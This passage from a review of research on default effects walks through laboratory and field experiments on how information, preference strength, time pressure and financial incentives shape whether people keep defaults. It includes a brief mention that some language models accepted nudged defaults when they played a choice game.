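A coin toss determined whether the person choosing saw two or five of the nine cards before deciding. This is a good way to vary payoff information, because the cards fix exactly how much he knows. If he sees four black cards and one red, black is in the majority unless the four hidden cards are all red. That happens one time in 16, so he is right 94% of the time. The last column below gives the results of the formula above for an honest setter.

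| Cards seen | How often | Chance that the leading colour is the majority | Chance that an honest default is right if it contradicts that colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One red, one black | 25% | 50% (no leading colour) | no contradiction possible |
| Three of one colour, two of the other | 31% | 69% | 65% |
| Two of the same colour | 25% | 77% | 54% |
| Four of one colour, one of the other | 16% | 94% | 21% |
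| Five of the same colour | 3% | 100% | 0% |

The setter knew more than the person choosing about four times in five. But someone who had seen two cards of the same colour had almost equal reason to follow or reject a default that contradicted those cards, even if the setter was honest.

Setters' interests varied across three groups of 96 participants. In the first group, setters earned points when the person choosing answered correctly, so both had the same interests. In the second, half of the setters earned points this way, and the other half earned points whenever the person chose red, even if red was wrong. The person choosing didn't know which kind of setter they had. In the third group, every setter earned points when the person chose red.

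| Setters' interests | Default matched the setter's message | People accepted the default | Expected acceptance if people had gone by their cards alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 98% | 90% | 62% |
| Half shared, half selfish | 75% | 74% | 56% |
| Selfish | 56% | 58% | 52% |

The acceptance rates overstate the default's influence, because someone who accepts a red default may have been about to say red anyway. The last column corrects for this, using the design of the game and assuming that people with one card of each colour would otherwise have guessed. The default raised acceptance by about 28 percentage points with shared interests, 18 with mixed interests and 6 with selfish ones. As the model predicts, defaults from people with the same interests were persuasive and defaults from selfish people barely were.

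The selfish setters were slightly more honest than their self-interest justified. After a red message, they set red 99% of the time. After a black one, they should always have lied, but the overall figures imply that they told the truth about 13% of the time. Those who told the truth tended to score higher on a personality questionnaire measuring reluctance to manipulate others for gain. Reasoning test scores and school mathematics grades made no difference, so Altmann and colleagues attribute the extra honesty to a preference for honesty rather than confusion about the rules.

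The results supported the prediction about information. People who had seen four or five cards of one colour almost always opted out when the default contradicted their cards, and the kind of setter they faced made no significant difference. Those who knew less than the setter were much more willing to accept the default, and more so when her interests matched theirs. The same people were well informed or not depending on the cards, so the difference can't be due to careful people knowing more.

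The people who made mistakes were the moderately informed, whose own evidence was right 69% or 77% of the time. When a selfish setter chose the default, they should have ignored any default that contradicted their evidence, but they accepted about 20% of these defaults. Selfish setters chose red 93% of the time, and their red defaults were right only about 52% of the time, so people who followed one gave up decent evidence for almost none. With mixed setters, moderately informed people accepted 40 to 50% of contradicting defaults, compared with the 20 to 30% implied by the model.

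Altmann and colleagues then compared people's answers with those they would have given by following their own cards. When interests were shared, the default improved the results of the less informed, especially those who had seen one card of each colour, or three of one colour and two of the other. Those with one card of each colour gained from defaults even when the setters were selfish, since they had nothing to lose by following them. People with the best information did about as well as they would have done without a default. When the setters were selfish or mixed, people who had seen two cards of the same colour did worse than if they had followed their own cards. Having a moderate amount of information was riskier than having none, because these people had useful evidence and sometimes failed to rely on it.

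In a revised version of the paper, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2015) add that people who scored low on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to follow a selfish setter's default against their own evidence. Acceptance of selfish defaults also fell over the 50 rounds, so some people learned to distrust them.

The game is simpler than most real choices, in ways that favour the model. Everyone knew how reliable the setter's message was and, in two of the three groups, exactly how she was paid. A new employee knows neither of these things about her pension fund's default. The people choosing also knew that they wanted to name the right colour. The experiment is therefore good evidence that better payoff information weakens a default when everything else is held constant, but it provides no evidence about weak or uncertain preferences.

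### When finding out costs something

In the card game, players were given information without having to look for it. More often people have to find it themselves, by reading a price sheet or calling an insurer, and then the default can affect how much they know.

Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2023), in *Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents*, designed a game of this kind. A player chooses one of two or five baskets, each holding some number of each of two or five types of prize. The player can see how many points each type is worth but not how many of each type a basket holds, and uncovering any one of these numbers costs 2 points. In half of the 32 games, the player is first offered a default basket and can accept it unseen or decline it and play as usual.

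The default is always the basket with the most prizes. This is certain to be the best basket if all types of prize are worth the same, but it may not be if one type is worth far more than the others. Suppose prize A is worth 29 points and prize B is worth 1. A basket with six As and ten Bs has 16 prizes worth 184 points, while a basket with eight As and two Bs has 10 prizes worth 234. The default is advice that suits a person with average tastes, and the value of the prizes determines how unusual the player's tastes are. A player who understood this would accept the default when the prizes had similar values and look inside the baskets when they didn't.

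In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) report that human players chose a basket 88% of the time when the game offered it as the default and 51% of the time when it didn't. Their average score was 161 points without the default and 175 with it, compared with 150 for picking at random and 184 for playing as well as possible. Cherep and colleagues also had eight language models play the game. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini took the default almost every time it was offered, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took it about as often as people did.

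People accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket, which wasn't foolish, because they had to decide before they could see inside. In the card game, by contrast, people who knew better rejected a bad default. With the baskets, anyone could have known better by spending a few points, but the default gave them a reason not to. If the default is good on average, looking is worth less, so people look less and then can't tell when the default is bad for them. A survey finding that people who keep a default know less than people who leave it would therefore be equally consistent with ignorance causing the default effect and with the default causing the ignorance.

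Thirty points were worth only one cent, so the 14 points that the default added came to about half a cent, and uncovering a number cost less than a tenth of a cent. Whether people would look harder if a basket were worth $1,000 depends on whether the cost of looking also rises, a question that also arose in the frictional model.

### What experience teaches about a default

People also learn about defaults from experience. Someone who pays for breakdown cover every year and never breaks down may start declining it. Roth, Waldman and Erev (2024), in *The impact of experience on the tendency to accept recommended defaults*, studied the effects of this kind of learning over 100 rounds with immediate feedback.

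In each round, participants chose between two buttons, one of which was labelled "recommended default for most users". The buttons swapped places at random, so only the label identified the default. After choosing, participants saw how many points each button gave. The default gave a random number of points between −10 and 10. In one version, the alternative always gave 0.1 points less. In the second version, the default was protective because the alternative gave 1 point more in 90% of rounds but 10 points less in the other 10%, which again made it worse by 0.1 points on average.

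| | Default always better | Default protects against rare losses |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 180 people, default needs a click | 88% accepted | 36% accepted |
| Second study, 165 people, default already selected | 89% accepted | 33% accepted |

Participants trusted the label at first. In the first study, a little over 70% of first choices went to the default, and in the second, where the computer had already selected it, 90% did. Participants for whom the default was always better kept accepting it, but those with the protective default abandoned it within a few rounds, and only 38% were keeping it by the third round of the second study. Without the label, they would have picked the better button half the time by chance. So they were using the recommendation to pick the worse option, a negative default effect that arose without a seller trying to exploit them.

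Roth and colleagues explain this by supposing that people rely on a small sample of past rounds. Suppose a person recalls five rounds at random and picks whichever button did better in them. The chance that none of the five includes the rare loss is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and in that case the default looks worse and she rejects it. If at least one includes the loss, the default looks better and she accepts it. She should therefore accept the default about 41% of the time, not far above the rates in the table. In the first study, acceptance fell to around 25% and later rose to about 40%.

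Some of their predictions failed. They expected behaviour to change gradually over the 100 rounds, but nearly all the change came in the first 20. They therefore registered a new prediction about the averages for the second study, and it held. They also checked whether a minority of people who reacted only to the latest round could explain the results, but found no significant link between reacting this way and rejecting the default. People who accepted the default in their first two rounds were more likely to accept it in the last 20, with a correlation of 0.35 in the first study and 0.27 in the second.

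By the end, these participants had plenty of payoff information from 100 results. That experience made the protective default much less popular than at the start, but the other default no less popular. Whether experience weakens a default therefore depends on how the default usually looks from day to day, and protective defaults such as insurance usually look like a waste of money. The mistake lost players only 0.1 points a round on average, whereas real insurance can protect people from losses they could not afford. A player who simply disliked losing the extra point most of the time would also have behaved this way.

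Roth and colleagues also argue that the reversal occurs only when the label lets people follow a strategy they couldn't follow without it, such as always picking the button that isn't recommended. If the risky button stayed on the left throughout, participants could find it without any label. They didn't run that version, but their model predicts an ordinary positive default effect after 100 rounds, with 46% choosing the safe option when it is the default and 40% when there is no default.

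### Default effects that advice cannot explain

In a second laboratory experiment in *Communicating through Defaults* (Altmann, Falk and Grunewald 2025), the published version of the card study, people were more likely to follow a default than to accept equally informative advice. A rational person who cared only about the information would have treated the two alike, so something else also makes defaults persuasive. It could be the ease of accepting a default or an endowment effect. People might also trust a setter who commits to an option more than one who merely recommends it, in which case the extra persuasion would still be a form of endorsement. In the paper's representative survey, consumers commonly saw defaults as strategic choices by whoever set them. This suggests that people are not as naive about defaults as one might fear, even if they follow them more than the information warrants.

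Other studies test how much of the default effect remains when the default is uninformative. An experiment in Afghanistan did this by assigning employees' savings defaults by lottery. In a Dutch survey about pensions, the default effect was 19 to 28 points when the default implied advice and 11 to 22 points when it didn't, so about 70% of the effect remained, going by the middle of each range. A study in Bonn of people who avoid information also found a default effect that advice cannot explain. So unclear payoffs make people rely on defaults, sometimes rightly, but many people keep a default even when they have no reason to think it is good advice.

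## Experiments that measure preference strength, knowledge and time to decide

To test whether defaults have the largest effect when preferences are weak, researchers have to measure preference strength separately from that effect. Johnson and Goldstein instead inferred weak preferences from the default effect, which makes the claim impossible to refute.

People can see accepting a default as weaker evidence of a preference than choosing against one. In *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences* (Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, 2025), 120 American adults saw illustrated stories about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate at school. The children's parents had put a star on one snack to mark it as a good choice, but each child could take either. When a child took broccoli, participants thought the child liked it much more than chocolate if the star was on the chocolate, but only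 a little more if the star was on the broccoli. When a child took chocolate, the star made no difference, presumably because participants already assumed that children like chocolate. Earlier experiments found that people also infer weaker preferences from organ donors and salad eaters who only accepted a default.

In the frictional model, this inference is correct on average. In the earlier example of two dental plans, the three employees who switch to plan A prefer it to plan B by an average of $63, while the seven who keep plan A when it is the default prefer it by an average of only $29. But if half the employees never read the email about the plans, those who keep plan A could include someone who would pay $200 to have plan B. So whether the inference is correct depends on which model is right, and the experiments are supposed to help settle that.

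### Keeping a default and being moved by it

Even when a study measures preferences separately, the share of people who keep the default does not show how much the default influenced them. Suppose a shop sells a green and an ordinary version of a product. Among keen environmentalists, 80% buy the green version when it is the default and 50% when the ordinary version is. Among other customers, 60% and 30% do. The environmentalists keep the green default more often than the others (80% against 60%) and the ordinary default less often (50% against 70%). Yet changing the default shifts the share buying green by 30 percentage points in both groups, so the environmentalists' strong views have not reduced its effect.

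Taube and Vetter (2019), in *How green defaults promote environmentally friendly decisions*, found that environmental attitudes affected whether people accepted a default, but not how much the default changed their choices. Van Gestel, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *Motivated by Default*, list this paper with three others, including Vetter and Kutzner (2016), in which attitudes and defaults predicted choices independently of each other.

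De Ridder and colleagues draw a different conclusion from similar evidence. They cite the finding that people with strong environmental attitudes accepted green defaults more often and other defaults less often as an explicit test of whether preferences limit the effect of defaults. But the shop example shows that this pattern can occur even when the default effect is the same for everyone.

*The power of green defaults*, a study of German survey data, found that households automatically enrolled in renewable electricity tend to stay enrolled, especially if they are concerned about climate change. This shows which households' preferences match the default, but it doesn't by itself show whose choices the default changed.

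*Nudging the Poor and the Rich* (Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert, 2019) compares Swiss households' actual electricity contracts with the contracts the same households chose in a survey that offered the same options without a default. The survey measures what households want independently of the default's effect, as long as they answer as they would with a real bill. The default reduced greenhouse gas emissions but led poorer households to pay more for electricity than they wanted to.

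### When a smaller effect is only arithmetic

The size of a default effect in percentage points also depends on how many people would choose the option anyway. Statisticians often measure changes in probability in logits. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so adding one logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. If 50% of a group would choose an option without the default, the odds are 1 to 1, and a default that adds one logit raises them to 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If 90% would choose it, the odds are 9 to 1, and the same default raises them to about 24 to 1, or 96%. The default adds 23 percentage points in the first group and 6 in the second, although the shift in logits is the same.

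De Ridder and colleagues describe an experiment in which a default encouraging people to reuse their towels had a much smaller effect on the very environmentally conscious, who intended to reuse them anyway. This difference could easily arise even if the default pushed everyone equally hard, because people who already intend to reuse their towels have little room to change. The experiment therefore doesn't show that firm views weaken the push.

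A hotel manager who wants to know how many towels a default will save should count percentage points, which will show that guests already keen to reuse towels add little to the total. But people who say that firm views protect us from defaults usually mean that a default is less able to change the mind of someone who feels strongly. A smaller difference in percentage points can't establish that by itself, because it could also arise if most keen supporters were going to agree anyway.

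In the frictional model, stronger preferences reduce the default effect in both percentage points and logits when preferences for and against the option are evenly balanced. Doubling the strength of everyone's preferences cuts the effect from 68 points to 38, or from 3.3 logits to 1.6. A study therefore avoids the scale problem if the effect differs between groups in both points and logits, or if the groups would choose the option about equally often without a default.

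### Motivation measured beforehand

Van Gestel and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with British adults and measured motivation before anyone saw a default. Participants rated how committed they were to a goal such as healthy eating, how important it was to them, and how happy or unhappy they would be if they succeeded or failed. They also answered questions about their reasons for pursuing the goal, such as personal values or pressure from other people.

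| Choice | People | Default | Result without the default | Result with the default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of four groceries, over ten rounds | 635 | One of the healthier products | 27% chose it | 33% chose it |
| Up to 14 green features for a rented flat, at £2 to £8 a month each | 534 | All 14 features | 6.2 features | 11.7 features |
| Spending five extra minutes on a survey, unpaid | 544 | The longer survey | 37% agreed | 47% agreed |

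Only the survey experiment involved a real choice. More motivated people chose the healthy or green option more often, whether or not it was the default. In the survey experiment, motivation to help other people made no difference, but motivation to live sustainably did, perhaps because the survey was supposed to be about sustainability. The default effect did not differ significantly between more and less motivated people in any of the experiments.

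In the experiment with the flat, each extra point on the seven-point scale of commitment to sustainable living was associated with half an extra feature. Someone at the top of the scale would therefore choose about three more features than someone at the bottom, while the default added 5.5 for both. This suggests that a firm commitment did not protect people from the default.

The other two experiments are much less informative. The default effect in the survey experiment was about 10 points overall, but if we split the participants into a more motivated half and a less motivated half, the difference between the halves would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The effect could have been 5 points in one half and 14 in the other without anyone noticing. The same margin in the grocery experiment is about 6 points, as large as the effect itself. For the flat, it is only 0.9 of a feature,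 so a difference of a quarter between the halves would probably have been detectable. Van Gestel and colleagues point out that they didn't test whether the effects were equivalent.

The scale problem is less of a worry here. Survey participation was near the middle of the range, and healthy choices were well below the middle. Tenants with the default chose nearly 12 of the 14 features, so the keenest tenants had little room to add more. That limit should have made the default look weaker among them.

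Hardly anyone in these experiments opposed the goals. Average motivation was around 5 out of 7, and in the experiment with the flat, fewer than a quarter of participants scored below the midpoint. Under the inverted U, firm opponents should resist a default, but there were too few of them to test this.

The questionnaires also asked about broad goals, whereas the default applied to particular products. A committed environmentalist may have no idea whether solar-powered outdoor lighting is worth £5 a month. Her preference about that product is weak or unformed despite her strong motive, so the default may affect her as much as anyone else. The experiments are evidence that caring about a subject doesn't protect people from defaults, but they provide little evidence about people who already know which option they want.

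De Ridder and colleagues state in the summary of their review that people can't be nudged into something they do not want. Some of their support is circular, such as the explanation that moving wholewheat bread to a more convenient place in supermarkets didn't increase sales because shoppers bought their usual loaf. They also cite an experiment on soda portions, in which people's thirst and concern for health determined what they chose whether or not there was a nudge. This shows that preferences matter, but not whether they make a nudge weaker.

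### What people know

The evidence that knowledge matters is better. Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, asked 825 Americans five questions about money, each with a mathematically correct answer. One was about how someone with $500 should pay down debts on two credit cards, one charging twice as much interest as the other. For each question, a computer randomly preselected the right answer, a wrong answer or nothing. Participants gave the right answer 78% of the time when it was the default, 71% when there was no default and 62% when a wrong answer was the default.

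Participants then took tests of financial literacy, on subjects such as shares and retirement accounts, and of numeracy, the ability to work with percentages and probabilities. Defaults affected people with low scores much more. Mrkva and colleagues tested this difference in logits, so it doesn't only reflect high scorers already knowing most of the answers. A good default multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 1.6 on average, by about 2.2 for someone one standard deviation below the average in financial literacy, and by about 1.2 for someone one standard deviation above.

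The instructions gave all the participants the same aim, to choose whatever was best financially, so the comparison comes close to separating the effect of payoff information from that of preference strength.

The same people also chose flight insurance, a laptop and a painkiller, which were choices with no correct answer. Those with low scores were again more likely to keep the default. In these choices, keeping the default is a fair measure of its influence because the preselected option varied between participants.

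Later experiments make it less likely that some general trait explains the results.

- With 428 people, a test of general reasoning ability didn't account for the effect of financial literacy. On half of the questions, a right answer could earn $2. People spent longer on those questions, but they were no more accurate to a statistically significant degree. Nor did the bonus shrink the gap between people with high and low financial literacy.
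- In April 2020, 305 people answered questions about avoiding COVID-19. Defaults helped those who were bad at working with numbers about health more than those who were good at it, but financial literacy made no detectable difference. A test of health literacy gave an unclear result, probably because nearly everyone scored well.
- In a sample of 212 members of the public and 75 business students, the default effect was more than five times larger among people with below-average financial literacy.

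Socioeconomic status, a combination of income, education and occupation, also mattered in most of the experiments. In the first, the default effect was 2.2 times larger in the bottom half of the sample than in the top half. But the difference nearly vanished once Mrkva and colleagues accounted for financial literacy and numeracy, and there was no difference in the experiment that included business students. Low socioeconomic status therefore seems to matter mainly because it goes with knowing less about the choice. De Ridder and colleagues add that most of the evidence of stronger effects on poorer people comes from defaults with financial consequences, and that a handful of studies found no difference.

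People's financial literacy was not randomly assigned, so something else about them could explain the pattern. Creating differences in literacy experimentally would be difficult because training has only a small, short-lived effect on financial knowledge. But in the card experiment by Altmann and colleagues, which randomly varied how much each person knew, better-informed people were also much more willing to reject a default. The two sets of evidence make up for each other's weaknesses. In another experiment, environmental economists choosing carbon offsets showed no default effect, which also fits the pattern, although there was no comparison group of novices.

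Mrkva and colleagues also analysed survey answers from 753 Americans whose employers had enrolled them in a pension automatically. About half had kept the default investments, and slightly fewer the default contribution. People with lower status and less financial sophistication were more likely to keep both. But there was no comparison group without these defaults, so the result might partly reflect who was happy with the default anyway.

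People underestimate how much defaults affect them. Participants in the first experiment expected to answer correctly 65% of the time with a good default and 64% with a bad one, but they actually did so 78% and 62% of the time. Asking people whether a default influenced them is therefore a poor way to measure its effect.

### Two seconds to decide

Defaults might also be stronger when people are less engaged, for example because they have little time to think. White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, gave Americans a ten-cent bonus and asked whether they would donate it to charity. Participants read about the offer, learned what would happen if they did nothing, and explained the rule in their own words. They then had either two seconds or unlimited time to answer. The donation was real in some experiments and imaginary in others.

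| | People | Default effect with two seconds | Default effect with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 | 119 | 42 points | −7 points |
| Experiment 3 | 222 | 54 points | 17 points |
| Experiment 4, nationally representative | 637 | about 56 points | 2 points |
| Pooled data, including pilot studies | 2,359 | 45 points | 10 points |

With unlimited time, the default effect was statistically significant in the pooled data but not in any single experiment. The scale problem does not affect these results, because donation rates with unlimited time were between 50% and 74%, which left plenty of room for a default to change them. In logits, the pooled effect was nearly five times larger when people had two seconds to decide than when they had unlimited time.

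White and colleagues conclude that defaults have little influence unless people have to decide quickly. But participants could think about the offer for as long as they liked before the clock started, so the limit mostly restricted their time to click. Anyone who didn't click in time got the default. The formula for people who never notice a choice can also be used for people who run out of time. Suppose that 39% of the two-second group failed to act and that the rest chose as people with unlimited time did, with 61% donating under opt-out and 51% under opt-in. The donation rate would then be 76% under opt-out and 31% under opt-in, close to the actual rates of 78% and 33%.

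So the pooled results are about what we would expect if the time limit didn't affect anyone's thinking and only stopped four in ten people from answering. In Experiment 4, White and colleagues didn't tell some participants about the limit. The default effect was 65 points among these people and 46 among those who knew, which makes sense if a warning helps people click in time. White and colleagues suggest instead that the warning led people to correct for an unwanted influence. They also note that people with two seconds didn't report having too little time, which is some evidence against the simpler explanation.

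Their first experiment had no time limit but measured how long 122 people took to decide. The opt-out default increased donations among those who answered in under 1.6 seconds and reduced them among those who took more than 3.9 seconds. But keeping the default required no action on that page, whereas changing it meant clicking on a smiley face, so people who changed the default would tend to be slower. These people refuse to donate under opt-out and donate under opt-in, so the slow group would show a reversed default effect even if decision time did not affect anyone's choice.

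Other studies of less extreme time pressure found no effect. Dinner and colleagues' participants typically took between 20 seconds and a minute to choose a light bulb, and the quicker ones were no more likely to follow the default. Gärtner's 2018 study of people sharing money found that time pressure didn't strengthen a default. White and colleagues think that such studies gave people too much time. They may be right, but then the effect is limited to situations in which people barely have time to act, such as paying for a taxi while rushing to catch a flight.

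The donation results also show that small stakes don't guarantee a large default effect. Each donation was just ten cents, yet the pooled default effect with unlimited time was only 10 points. In the experiment by Van Gestel and colleagues, tenants imagined committing themselves to monthly payments, and the default raised the number of features they chose by 39% of the maximum. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

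### Thinking harder

*Do nudges make use of automatic processing?* (2020), an earlier pair of preregistered experiments also led by Van Gestel, used the same choice of green features. One of them varied mental load instead of time. In it, 840 people had to remember a pattern of dots while choosing. Half had an easy pattern of four dots in a line, and half had a hard one of five scattered dots, which left them less mental capacity for the choice. The default raised the number of features from 5.6 to 11.8, and the difficulty of the pattern made no difference. Among people with the default, an equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than about 0.8 of a feature between the easy and hard patterns.

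This fits the idea that people weren't thinking very hard about the features anyway, so distracting them made no difference. The other experiment therefore tried to make people think by telling half of its 372 participants to consider the choice carefully and to expect to give at least three reasons for it. The researchers predicted that this would weaken the default's effect. Those participants chose about one feature fewer both with and without the default, but the default still added 5.6 features on average.

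When the researchers analysed proportional changes instead of the number of features, there was a hint that careful thought altered the default effect (p = 0.067), but in the opposite direction to the prediction. Careful thought made the default effect slightly larger on this scale, because losing one feature is a larger proportional drop from about 5 than from about 11.

In a 2016 series of studies by Steffel and colleagues, a default had less effect when people who knew about it had to state their preferences before choosing, apparently because they considered the two sides more evenly. Making people take longer did not weaken the effect. De Ridder and colleagues report that asking people to list the good points of the alternative can eliminate a default effect.

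The difference may arise because people who have to justify their choice from a list of 14 preselected features can easily find reasons to keep them, while people who must first say what they want from a flat have something to compare the list with. If so, working out a preference protects people from a default better than general carefulness does, which supports the part of the popular claim about preference uncertainty.

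### People who are unsure what they want

In *The default pull*, Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues (2012) propose that people who are unsure respond to a default by asking whether they prefer it and looking for reasons why they might. Those reasons can change their preference even if they then reject the default.

In one experiment, 82 students at the University of Pennsylvania divided ten points between themselves and a stranger in each of four rounds. Each point was worth 25 cents. The possible divisions appeared in random order, and in three of the rounds the one at the top of the list was preselected, as if by accident. It gave the stranger nothing, half or everything. Students whose first round had no default gave away $2.09 of the $10 at stake over the four rounds. Those who started with the selfish default gave $1.47, compared with $2.71 for those who started with the equal split and $3.14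 for those who started with the default of giving everything.

Few students gave everything away even when that was the default, and many split the money equally instead. The default increased giving by about a dollar, but its effect would be tiny if measured as the share of people choosing the default option. Studies that use only that measure can miss this kind of influence.

The students also tended to repeat their first choice in later rounds, even though the default had changed and they had to search a reshuffled list to find it. Laziness or inattention can't easily explain that. Dhingra and colleagues think the first default helped the students decide how generous to be, and that the students then stuck to that decision. If so, their preferences would have seemed quite settled to anyone who asked after the first round, which is a good reason to measure preference strength before the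 default appears. White and colleagues didn't ask participants what they thought of donating until after they had chosen, so those answers may partly reflect the default.

However, Dhingra and colleagues didn't measure how unsure the students were. They inferred it from the default's effect on their choices, which is the circular inference again. Students may instead have taken the default as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. Of 26 students who noticed it and had to say why it was there, 18 suggested that someone might be trying to influence them. Dhingra and colleagues reply that only 3 of the 37 people they asked reported being influenced, but Mrkva and colleagues found that people are bad at judging that. Each starting default also had only about 20 students, so the amounts are imprecise.

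The review by de Ridder and colleagues cites more direct evidence on unclear preferences. In one study, people were easier to influence when they didn't much care about a task, and in another, when they felt more torn about the choice. Both studies tried to influence people with information about what others do, rather than with a default. A default may not affect people who are indifferent in the same way as people who are torn, as many patients are about their treatment.

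### People who know what they want

In *Nudges for People Who Think*, a 2026 conference paper, Ostrovksy, Szollosi and Szanto asked people to set an imaginary thermostat, a choice familiar to almost everyone, with a default somewhere between 14°C and 32°C. The temperatures they chose had no systematic relationship to the default, and didn't differ systematically from those of people who had no default. Participants mostly explained their choices by comfort and cost, and many were suspicious of the default, especially when it was extreme. In a second experiment, the researchers justified the default on grounds of comfort, money or the environment. This changed the temperatures very little, and people mostly relied on their own reasons.

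The popular claim predicts this result if people have firm preferences about temperature, and participants' explanations are some independent evidence that they do. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and the experiment had no comparison group with weaker preferences. Participants also knew from experience what 18°C feels like, so they had good payoff information as well as firm preferences. A default of 32°C is also such obviously bad advice that it might fail even with someone who had never thought about heating.

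Asking the same people to set the temperature of a greenhouse for orchids would help separate these explanations. If the defaults changed the greenhouse settings but not the living-room ones, general suspicion of defaults couldn't explain the difference. To separate the effect of firm preferences from that of good information, the researchers would also need to tell some participants which temperatures orchids can survive.

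## Field experiments with real money

The people who set an imaginary thermostat had no heating bill to pay, and most laboratory participants can gain or lose only a few dollars. In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign the default for a choice people face anyway, such as how much of their salary to save or which electricity tariff to be on.

In field experiments, researchers can rarely control how much people know or care about the choice. They usually test a default on one group, such as experts or people short of money, and compare the result with studies that differ in many other ways. They learn more if they also vary the reward for choosing one option, or give the same people two choices that differ in importance.

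### People who know the subject or have already made plans

In 2008, people flying to a conference of environmental economists in Gothenburg could pay to offset the carbon emissions of their flights, at €10 from within Europe or €40 from elsewhere. In *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011) used the online registration form to test whether defaults affect people who presumably know a lot about the subject. The form preselected paying, not paying, or neither, in which case the economists had to choose before they could finish registering.

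Of the 240 people in the analysis, 39.3% paid under opt-in, 43.2% under opt-out and 46.8% with no default. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.63). The percentages imply that only 89 people had the opt-in form and 74 the opt-out form, so the 4-point difference between them has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the true effect could be anywhere from −11 to +19 points. The article gives a margin of about 6 points for each percentage, which would be right for groups of 240 but not for groups of about 80. The result rules out an effect near the 40 points that Johnson and Goldstein found for organ donation, but not the 11 points that Chandrashekar and colleagues found when they repeated that experiment.

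Even if the default had no true effect, knowledge may not be the reason. Nobody without expertise filled in the same form, and Löfgren and colleagues concluded that experience weakens defaults by comparing their result with earlier studies of other people. Environmental economists probably also have strong preferences about carbon offsets, which could explain the result equally well. Of the people who faced the higher fee, 24% paid it, against 53% at the lower fee, but too few people faced the higher fee to show whether the default mattered less at that price.

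Bronchetti, Dee and colleagues, in *When a Nudge Isn't Enough* (2013), tested a default on people who mostly had other plans for their tax refunds. At eight centres near Philadelphia, volunteers prepared free tax returns for people with household incomes below $50,000. During the 2010 tax season, 259 people who were due a refund received one of two worksheets, which alternated in each volunteer's pad. On the opt-in version, people could write down an amount to invest in US savings bonds. On the opt-out version, the volunteer had circled about 10% of the refund, which would go into bonds unless the person wrote down a different amount.

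About 9% of people bought bonds under opt-in, and the opt-out worksheet made no detectable difference. Bronchetti and colleagues calculate that the default effect was at most about 8 percentage points, so this null result is much more precise than the one for the economists.

Bronchetti and colleagues think the savings bond default failed because it contradicted people's firm intentions to spend their refunds. The average refund was about $1,900, more than a tenth of the average annual income of about $18,000. Nearly 70% of those who answered a question about bills were having trouble paying them, and three quarters expected to spend the refund. Someone with credit card debt would usually do better to repay it than to buy low-interest bonds. Bronchetti and colleagues also asked the volunteers why people were reluctant to buy bonds. Weighted by the number of people they had served, 79% of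 volunteers thought specific spending plans were an important reason.

This fits the popular claim about preference strength, but there were too few people without such plans to test it properly. People also had to decide before they left the centre, so nobody could end up with bonds by putting off opting out. Bronchetti and colleagues acknowledge that this could also explain why their default failed when savings defaults in workplaces succeed. Unclear payoffs didn't help the default either. About half of the volunteers, weighted in the same way, thought an important reason for people's reluctance was that they didn't know enough about bonds to feel comfortable buying them, so confusion may have made people refuse the bonds instead of trusting the worksheet.

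People who stick to their spending plans despite a default may still change them for money. In a later survey experiment, Despard and co-authors asked people whether they would save part of their refund. Only 16% said yes without any incentive, but 71% did when they would receive an extra 25 cents for every dollar saved. Nobody had to act on these answers, so they probably exaggerate the change. Still, they suggest that many people who plan to spend their refund prefer spending to saving by less than 25 cents per dollar. Even a moderate preference may therefore be enough to override a default if people have to decide on the spot.

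### Raising the reward for one option

Blumenstock and colleagues varied the reward for saving in an experiment with 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Each employee received a new savings account linked to their salary. A lottery set the starting contribution at either 0% or 5% of salary, and a separate lottery set Roshan's match, paid after six months, at 0%, 25% or 50% of the employee's savings. Employees could change their contribution to anything from 0% to 10% by contacting human resources in person or by phone, email or text message. They could withdraw their own savings at any time, but lost the match if they did so within the six months.

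The table below shows how many employees were saving after two months.

| Employer's match | Saving, with a 0% default | Saving, with a 5% default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% | 47 points |
| 25% | 27% | 71% | 44 points |
| 50% | 57% | 86% | 29 points |

Across all employees, the default raised participation by 40 percentage points. Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that Roshan would have had to offer a match of about 50%, at a cost of roughly $88 per employee, to get as many people saving as the 5% default did without any match. The table suggests a slightly lower match, since the 48% who saved under the default alone lies between the 27% and 57% who joined on their own for matches of 25% and 50%. A 25% match was enough to raise the average amount saved by as much as the default did, because most employees who joined on their own chose to save the maximum of 10%,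 while many of those enrolled by default stayed at 5%.

Raising the match from nothing to 50% increased the share of savers by 56 percentage points among employees whose default was 0%, and by 38 points among those whose default was 5%. Blumenstock and colleagues describe the response to the match as the same under either default, but in percentage points that is only roughly true.

The default effect was therefore smaller when the reward for saving was large, as the popular claim predicts, but part of the decline arose because participation had less room to rise. With a 25% match, the default shifted participation by 1.9 logits. The same shift with a 50% match would have raised participation from 57% to about 90%, or 33 points, compared with the actual effect of 29. So most of the drop from 44 to 29 points could have occurred even if the default's effect in logits had stayed the same. The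 effect in logits was much larger with no match, but that figure depends on the one employee out of 161 who joined without a default or a reward.

The amounts people saved are better evidence for the claim. The 5% default raised average contributions by 2.4% of salary when there was no match and by 2.2% when the match was 25%. When the match was 50%, it raised them by only 0.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Many employees who started at 5% with the 50% match moved up to 10%, as did most of those who started at 0% and joined.

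Even so, 43% of the employees with a 50% match and a 0% default were saving nothing after two months. An employee on the median salary of about $5,400 a year could have earned roughly $135 from the match, or 30% of a month's pay, by saving 10% of their salary for six months. Some may not have been able to spare the money, but the default also mattered, since only 14% of those with the same match and a 5% default saved nothing.

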